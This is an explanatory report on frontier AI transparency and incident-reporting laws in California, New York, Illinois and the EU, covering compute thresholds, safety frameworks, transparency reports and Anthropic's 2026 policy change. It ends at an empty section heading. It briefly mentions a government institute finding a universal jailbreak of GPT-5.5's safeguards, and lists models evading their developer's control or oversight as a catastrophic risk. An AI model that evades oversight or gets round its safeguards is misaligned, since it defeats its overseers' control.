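# Mandated transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI developers

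## What the laws require and which developers they cover

Transparency laws for frontier AI require companies that develop the most powerful AI models to publish their safety policies, report on each new model and notify a public authority of serious incidents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such laws since 2024. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules in August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

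An AI model of this type is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the program handles a huge body of text, images or code well. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set and can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier models are the most advanced foundation models, which the three American states define as those trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to do that many.

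The company that trains a frontier model knows much more about it than outsiders do. Its staff chose the training data and ran the tests for dangerous abilities. They may have worked with versions that lack the public product's safeguards, or used the model inside the company well before its release. They can also see records of customers misusing the model or of the model behaving strangely. Outside researchers and officials can do little more than question the released product and read what the company chooses to publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a response to this gap. The legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently to protect the public. It gave no examples, so the findings are better evidence of the legislature's motive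 than of the size of the gap.

The EU requires AI developers both to disclose information and to take safety measures. A disclosure rule alone would let a developer leave a risk in place as long as it disclosed the risk. Under *Article 55* of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a provider (roughly, a developer that puts a model on the market) must test its most capable models, assess and reduce the risks they pose, protect them against attackers, and report serious incidents. Only the last of these is a disclosure duty, so a provider with weak security would be in breach even if it described its weaknesses fully.

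The American laws rely much more on disclosure. They require a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, and the state can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework. None of the three states sets a level of danger above which a model must stay off the market. Because the developer sets the standard that the state enforces, an undemanding framework is easier to comply with than a strict one. California adopted this design after its governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

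### The four regimes

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has two signing dates because, under a state procedure described in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the governor agrees on changes with legislative leaders and signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes the changes as a separate bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeals the earlier version and replaces it with one that mostly follows California's wording.

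The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same model and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* dates the act to 6 July 2026, while the law firm Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not need to have a framework, or have it audited, until a year later.

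The EU's AI Act is older than the state laws and covers far more kinds of AI systems. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose models (roughly what the states call foundation models) has applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission could not enforce that chapter for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, powers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Euronews wrote in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that this change made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

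Article 55 is short, and the practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following it, but otherwise they must show the European Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

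| Regime | Signed | In force | Who receives reports | Kinds of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Safety framework; transparency reports; summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports; no false statements; whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, without the whistleblower provisions; also registration and a share of the office's costs |
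| Illinois Act | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incidents also to the Attorney General | As in California; also registration, fees and a yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Act dated 13 June 2024; Code published 10 July 2025 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Model evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation; cybersecurity; incident reports |

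### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The state duties turn on a single defined term, catastrophic risk, and the definition is the same in all three acts. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer's work includes storing the model as well as building, using and deploying it. The harm must arise from one incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

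- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Three exclusions further narrow the definition of catastrophic risk. A risk does not count if it comes from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook creates no catastrophic risk by doing so. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The acts also disregard falls in share value, so a leak that reduced a company's market value by billions of dollars would not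 meet the $1 billion test because of that loss.

The wording excludes some large harms. If a criminal gang used a model to break into a bank and steal $2 billion, with a person approving every step, the theft would probably not qualify, because the model acted under human supervision. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would also total $2 billion, but they would not qualify because the harm must come from a single incident.

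*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the products that other companies build on a model. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the EU's sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and it doesn't list things the model must do. Widespread discrimination by products that share one underlying model could therefore be a systemic risk in the EU without being a catastrophic risk in California.

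"High-impact capabilities" are defined as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

### Who has to comply

Under the state acts, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model or starting to train one. The acts count computing power the company intends to use as well as what it has already used, so coverage can begin on the first day of a training run. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue from all sources of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A small laboratory inside a big corporation therefore counts as large from the start, while an independent start-up that spends heavily on training but sells little does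 not. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. In California and Illinois, it must not silence or punish safety staff who report a danger.

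The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. They must write and follow a safety framework, and include summaries of their risk assessments in each transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. For them, the ban on false statements also covers claims about complying with the framework. New York and Illinois require them to register and contribute to administrative costs, and the Illinois audits apply only to them. The California Legislature said it divided developers this way to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it.

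In all three acts, the civil penalties for failing to report or publish apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with less than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model and conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

The EU applies no revenue test. Its rules cover any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets the test for the stricter duties. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the states' figure, is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and so to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally,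 poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for some purpose, raises the question of who counts as the developer. In the EU, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The state acts are less clear, because they count the original training run together with later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Under this wording, a company that only modified another's model could qualify as a frontier developer.

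### A worked example

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a rule of thumb:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many recent models use only part of their network for any one token, so the formula counts only the parameters active for that token.

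Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 4% short of the states' threshold, so this model creates no obligations for the developer under the three acts. The developer might then improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. If this adds 10% to the computation, the total is 1.056 × 10^26. The acts count later training, so the model is now a frontier model and its developer a frontier developer. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six, so the extra computation corresponds to only about 3 trillion tokens of attempts, compared with 40 trillion tokens in the original run.

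The same model passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the way through its first training run. Its developer had chosen the model's size and the amount of data beforehand, so it knew the model would pass the threshold, and the two-week period for notifying the Commission could run from when it knew.

The formula is an approximation, so a company this close to a threshold would need to check its actual computing records. Most developers will not be this close and will know from a training run's budget which side they are on.

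### The dispute over compute thresholds

The main attraction of a compute threshold is its convenience. The main complaint is that it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's dangerous abilities, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for some dangerous skill halves every year. A model that has the skill and takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train is well above the threshold in the state laws. Two years later, an equally dangerous model takes 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If its developer has trained nothing bigger, the laws don't require that developer to publish a transparency report or report incidents. The California Legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose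 significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models, because unremarkable ones cross it as computing gets cheaper. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. That threshold dates from 2023, and both experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to revise it. The states' threshold is ten times higher, so fewer models reach it for now. KPMG estimates that only a few companies meet both the compute and the revenue thresholds today, but that the number could rise quickly by 2030.

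No single threshold can exclude the ordinary models and still cover the efficient, dangerous ones. Raising it would exempt more models of both kinds, while lowering it would bring more of them under the law.

Defenders of compute thresholds answer that they are easy to apply and that governments can update them. They have a strong case on ease, because a developer can work out whether it will cross the threshold before training starts, from figures it has already chosen. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't begin until a model exists, and their results depend on the skill of the testers, who often work for the developer. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must weigh how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

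The Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act, and Article 51 mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. Changing the threshold in California, New York or Illinois requires a new statute. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the legislature once a year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The New York and Illinois agencies may propose amendments in annual reports that begin in 2028 and 2029, respectively.

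The Commission has not yet used even the easier power. An internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But as of April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, and it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of the Act as at 27 July 2026.

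The better answer to the efficiency objection is the European Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It lists the model's results in capability evaluations, its number of users and its access to tools among the criteria. This power keeps the threshold for ordinary cases and allows the Commission to catch an efficient, dangerous model that falls below it, provided that somebody notices the model. The same internal note put further work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to set aside. The three state acts give no official this power, so a dangerous model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train will stay outside them until a legislature changes the definition.

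## Writing and publishing a safety framework

California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to have a safety framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The law lists ten subjects, and the developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet this requirement, is one example of how a developer describes its approaches.

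| Subject | What the developer must describe | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | How it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice | Draws on ISO 42001 and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency |
| 2. Capability thresholds | How it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and tests whether a model has reached them | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control |
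| 3. Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in light of the tests | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| 4. Decision to deploy | How it reviews tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house | Tests before deployment, then a "holistic judgment" on whether the model has reached a threshold |
| 5. Third parties | How it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards | It "may" seek input from external experts |
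| 6. Updates | What triggers a revision, and how it decides that a changed model needs a new transparency report | A yearly assessment of the framework; lighter tests of models "from time to time" |
| 7. Security of model weights | How it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, including by insiders | Encryption, approval by several people, logging of access |
| 8. Incident response | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | A separate response plan, which the framework summarises |
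| 9. Governance | How it ensures that staff carry all this out | Legal and compliance reviews; board oversight of material updates |
| 10. Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including models that get around oversight | Covers internal use "in some cases" |

Some of these subjects were already common in voluntary policies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on the security of model weights, so a binding commitment may matter most for weight security.

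Because the law says "approaches", a developer must describe how it approaches using third parties but does not have to use any. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then chose to remove it from the final text.

### Specific and empty answers

OpenAI's answer on third parties has little substance. The company writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and that this may include independent evaluators or stress tests of its safeguards, but the passage does not commit it to consulting anyone.

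Anthropic makes firmer promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the voluntary safety policy it has published since 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, describes two of them. Once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. An independent reviewer must also examine the company's report on its models' risks if a model could automate the work of top research teams and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic (2026) adds that reviewers must be free of major conflicts of interest and will see the report with few or no redactions. The second promise depends on a remote condition, and Anthropic judges for itself whether a model meets it. The first is easy to check by finding out whether the yearly review took place.

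OpenAI is much more specific about capability thresholds. Its middle CBRN tier covers a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers therefore know to recruit novices and to compare the model with those tools. Because the year is fixed, the standard doesn't shift as other companies' models improve. The top cyberattack tier covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model could clearly pass or fail either test, though people might argue about borderline cases.

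### A standard that each developer writes for itself

SB 53 lets each developer set its own safety standard but legally requires the developer to follow it. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, explains why a legislature might choose this design. AI changes so fast that detailed rules written early may entrench ineffective practices, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the law has them design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, which government can verify. The guide says one of the choices California faces in implementing the law is how detailed a framework should be.

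The weakness is that developers have an incentive to promise little. Suppose a developer's framework says an outside team will test every model before release, but the developer releases four models in a year and skips the test for two. It has broken its framework, perhaps twice, and could owe $2 million. A competitor whose framework said only that an outside team "may" test its models would owe nothing, even if none were tested. Developers can't omit any of the ten required subjects, because the penalties also cover failure to publish a compliant document, but a vague paragraph on each may be enough.

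One reply is that companies earn trust by making precise promises and are criticized for vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The legal cost of precision is also small, since a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company it can apply to. Concern for reputation could easily outweigh it.

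xAI's record suggests that criticism is a weak restraint. In February 2025 its framework committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. By August that commitment had gone, "would" had become "may" in several places, and a promise to notify law enforcement immediately had become a statement that xAI "may" do so. SB 53 was still a bill at the time, so its penalties are at most part of the explanation. Stelling and colleagues marked xAI down for the changes, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed the August text as the company's latest framework the following July.

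Other critics object to the law's design. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance on a four-level scale, found only partial or vague alignment, and concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent". Those principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, so a disclosure law was likely to score badly.

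### What the EU, New York and Illinois ask for

The EU's Code of Practice prescribes much more of a framework's content. The Future of Life Institute lists several of the Code's measures alongside the companies' own frameworks. A signatory must always consider four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence campaigns. It must write scenarios for each risk and model them with state-of-the-art methods. Some of its testing should be open-ended, to catch behaviour that nobody predicted.

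The Code also calls for risk tiers, criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the reasoning behind both. A template from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, is based mainly on the Code and includes sections on deciding whether to accept a risk and on when models are likely to reach higher tiers. SB 53 requires neither, so a developer can cover all ten of California's subjects without stating how much risk it will accept.

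The Code has probably also affected what companies write for California. When Anthropic announced its SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. The March 2026 version also covers harmful manipulation, which the Code requires and SB 53 doesn't mention. OpenAI also covers manipulation, but sets no tiers for it and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand.

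OpenAI uses one document for both California and the EU. The document is OpenAI's complete framework in California, but in the EU it is the public summary of a framework that the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office. European officials may therefore see detail that Californian officials do not.

An early version of New York's act required outside evaluation, but CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped from the signed text. Illinois kept such a requirement. Its yearly audits could lead companies to write more precise frameworks, because an auditor will find it hard to certify compliance with a vague promise. But they could also encourage vagueness, since an auditor is more likely to catch a company breaking a precise promise.

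### How published frameworks score

Two groups have graded the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, with equal weight for each. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones. Two researchers did the scoring and two more checked it for consistency.

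The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies from A to F. The experts saw each framework's contents beside measures from the Code and decided for themselves how much weight to give each point. The institute then averaged their grades.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
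| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The median score in the SaferAI study was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so companies have already made much stronger commitments on individual criteria. Some of these commitments come from companies well behind the frontier, which may make ambitious promises more readily because they face less pressure to carry them out. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance in terms an outsider could verify. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

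The two rankings are similar, but this only weakly confirms them because the Institute borrowed SaferAI's structure for this part of its index. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third, with a score of 24%. Both sets of grades are partly out of date. SaferAI assessed an RSP that Anthropic has since replaced, and the Institute listed OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework instead of the May 2026 document.

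Neither group used SB 53's ten subjects as its criteria, so a low score is not evidence of a breach. SaferAI graded only the text, so a high score is not evidence of good conduct either. It points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card) after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

### Changing a framework

Under SB 53 a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

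Stelling and colleagues documented the kind of revision this rule is suited to. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling in the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. Version 3.0 of its framework changed this to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" and added a provision letting the company consider how much risk it was adding relative to competitors. Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons for the changes, so readers couldn't tell whether it had learned something or was weakening its commitments.

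A justification would help readers judge a change, but the rule lets a company change its framework in any way, including by weakening it, and the state has no power to reject the new version. The statute doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification. The 30-day period for publishing also appears to start when the change is made, so a developer could drop a test on 1 March, release a model without it on 5 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. Readers might notice sooner, because the model's transparency report must summarise the steps the developer took under its framework.

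OpenAI includes the rule in its own document. It promises to publish a changelog with reasons for material updates within 30 days, and to present such updates to a board committee.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied that it would stop if it lacked that protection.

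Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to keeping its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, previously a commitment for more capable models, is now an industry recommendation. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. It promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and published a list of safety goals that it calls nonbinding.

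Anthropic published its reasons the same day. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

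Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old pledge was also weaker than many people had assumed, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The Future of Life Institute was more critical, urging Anthropic to reverse the change and reporting that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

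SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, but on Anthropic's reading it didn't apply to the change. Anthropic had said in December that the Frontier Compliance Framework would be its document for SB 53 and that the RSP would remain voluntary. On that reading, the duty to comply never covered the pledge to pause, and the 30-day rule didn't cover its removal. An attorney general could dispute this, because the statute defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the RSP arguably fits that description.

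Winning that argument would have made little difference. Anthropic published the new policy and its justification on the day the change took effect, well within 30 days. California could not have forced the company to keep the old one. The state could have sought a penalty only if Anthropic had broken the pledge while it still applied, and even then the footnote might have given the company a defence.

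In the December announcement, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That protection covers only the document that serves as a company's legal framework. Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses separate documents for what the law requires and what goes beyond it. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers "baseline legal requirements", and its Preparedness Framework covers the additional practices (OpenAI, 2026). The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to both kinds of document, but a company can weaken a voluntary policy without giving notice or reasons. Anthropic does explain its changes to the RSP. By the end of May it had logged three more revisions, one of which clarified that the company remains free to pause (Anthropic, 2026).

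## Reporting on a new model, to the public and to regulators

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the public what the company found when it tested that particular model, which the safety framework doesn't include because it covers all of the company's frontier models. Developers also send regulators reports that the public does not see. The EU's AI Office gets a report on each model with systemic risk, and Cal OES gets summaries of the risks from models that companies use in-house.

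### What the public report contains

The basic report that every frontier developer must publish covers practical matters such as the release date and intended uses, but it does not show how dangerous the model is.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk from the model that they made under their framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
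- the other steps they took to follow the framework for this model.

The California Legislature set no length or level of detail for these summaries. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice. In *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the blogger tlevin thought that the law probably requires companies to go into enough detail about catastrophic risk, but that this would depend on how the state implements it.

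The item on outside evaluators especially needs detail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and after six hours found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A summary saying only that AISI had tested the safeguards would be true, but it could mislead readers into thinking AISI had properly tested the version customers got.

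A developer can comply by including the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. Most leading companies published system cards before the law existed. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called them an industry standard when xAI skipped one. Using the system card avoids duplication and puts the required summaries beside fuller test results. However, the developer does not have to mark which parts of the card meet which legal requirement. If an assessment seems to be missing, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company left it out or put it under another name. OpenAI and one of its critics are now arguing about this.

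### When a report is due

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a single customer access is enough, even without a public launch. The definition excludes access given mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate the model.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for cyber defence. In June 2026 Anthropic expanded the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. This almost certainly counts as deployment, even though the public can't use the model, because those organisations are using it to protect systems.

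It is harder to say when OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 was due. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, OpenAI first gave the model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed before the public release on 9 July. The report was due in June if the partners were mostly putting the model to work, but not until July if the preview was mainly for assessment, since it would then not count as a deployment.

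The statute does not define a substantial modification, but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. OpenAI writes that it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or thinks a model's risks have changed, partly to decide whether its report needs updating. It gives no measure of how much change is substantial. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to disclose how they decide.

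The question comes up often because companies keep changing their models after release. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it is "continually iterating" on its models, and that scores for older models may differ slightly from those in their original cards. SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, revised its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) to cover Grok 4.6, which it classed there as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. That summary is for a separate EU duty to describe training data, but a developer could treat a new version the same way under SB 53, as an update too small to need its own report.

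Developers can also launch new products without releasing a new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and later that month launched "dots", always-on agents that run on it. OpenAI added an appendix about dots to Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026). SB 53 may not have required the appendix, because its reporting duty depends on changes to the model, not on what the company builds with it.

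A series of small updates can make a public report out of date. Suppose a model succeeds at 30% of the tasks in a hacking test when its developer publishes the first report, and each of the next five updates adds four percentage points. The developer might reasonably call every update minor, yet the model now succeeds at 50% of the tasks and the public report still gives 30%. Comparing each update with the last version reported on, rather than the last version released, would prevent this, but the law lets the developer choose which comparison to make.

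### The Model Report for the AI Office

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the European market. The report covers the results of the company's risk assessments, its safeguards, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, so European officials can question the company's reasoning as well as its results. SB 53 requires summaries of the risk assessments and safeguards but doesn't require a company to justify releasing a model.

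Providers must also keep the report current. OpenAI says it will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training might have changed the model's capabilities, for example, or a new use might have made it riskier, or there might have been a serious incident. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will consider an update unnecessary if:

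- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's test.

The second exception could apply often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6. A company that released a more capable model every two months would be within a month of its next release about half the time. The older model might remain in wide use after its provider had decided not to update the model's report.

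OpenAI's framework treats the Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, but the Model Report goes to a regulator, the AI Office, while the transparency report must appear on the company's website. An assessment that OpenAI described only to the AI Office would not count towards its duty in California.

### Summaries of internal use for Cal OES

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis, legislators replaced this requirement late in the process with confidential summaries for Cal OES.

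The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

The statute doesn't list what a summary must contain. A developer doesn't have to name the model, say how many employees or automated agents use it, or attach the assessment. The statute also doesn't define internal use, which could mean anything from a few researchers testing a model to thousands of agents writing the company's code.

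The timing is also much looser than for the public report. If a company starts using a new model widely on 5 January and sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, Cal OES may first hear of the risks on 31 March, 12 weeks later. By then the company could have used the model to help build its successor.

### Developers choose what to assess

The main weakness of both California reports is that a developer summarises only the assessments it chose to make. The public report covers assessments made under the developer's own framework. The duty to report to Cal OES applies to "any" assessment of internal use, so a developer that made none has nothing to send. A reader who finds no result for some danger can't tell whether the developer thought it remote or never considered it.

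Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks have no process for detecting unfamiliar risks. If a new kind of danger appeared, most companies could publish a complete transparency report without having looked for it.

The law limits this freedom. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control, so a framework that ignored this risk would be hard to defend as compliant. A company that promises an assessment must carry it out and summarise the results, or face a penalty. The constraint is weaker for internal use. OpenAI's framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", and only for risks from models getting around oversight.

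### The complaint about GPT-6 Astra

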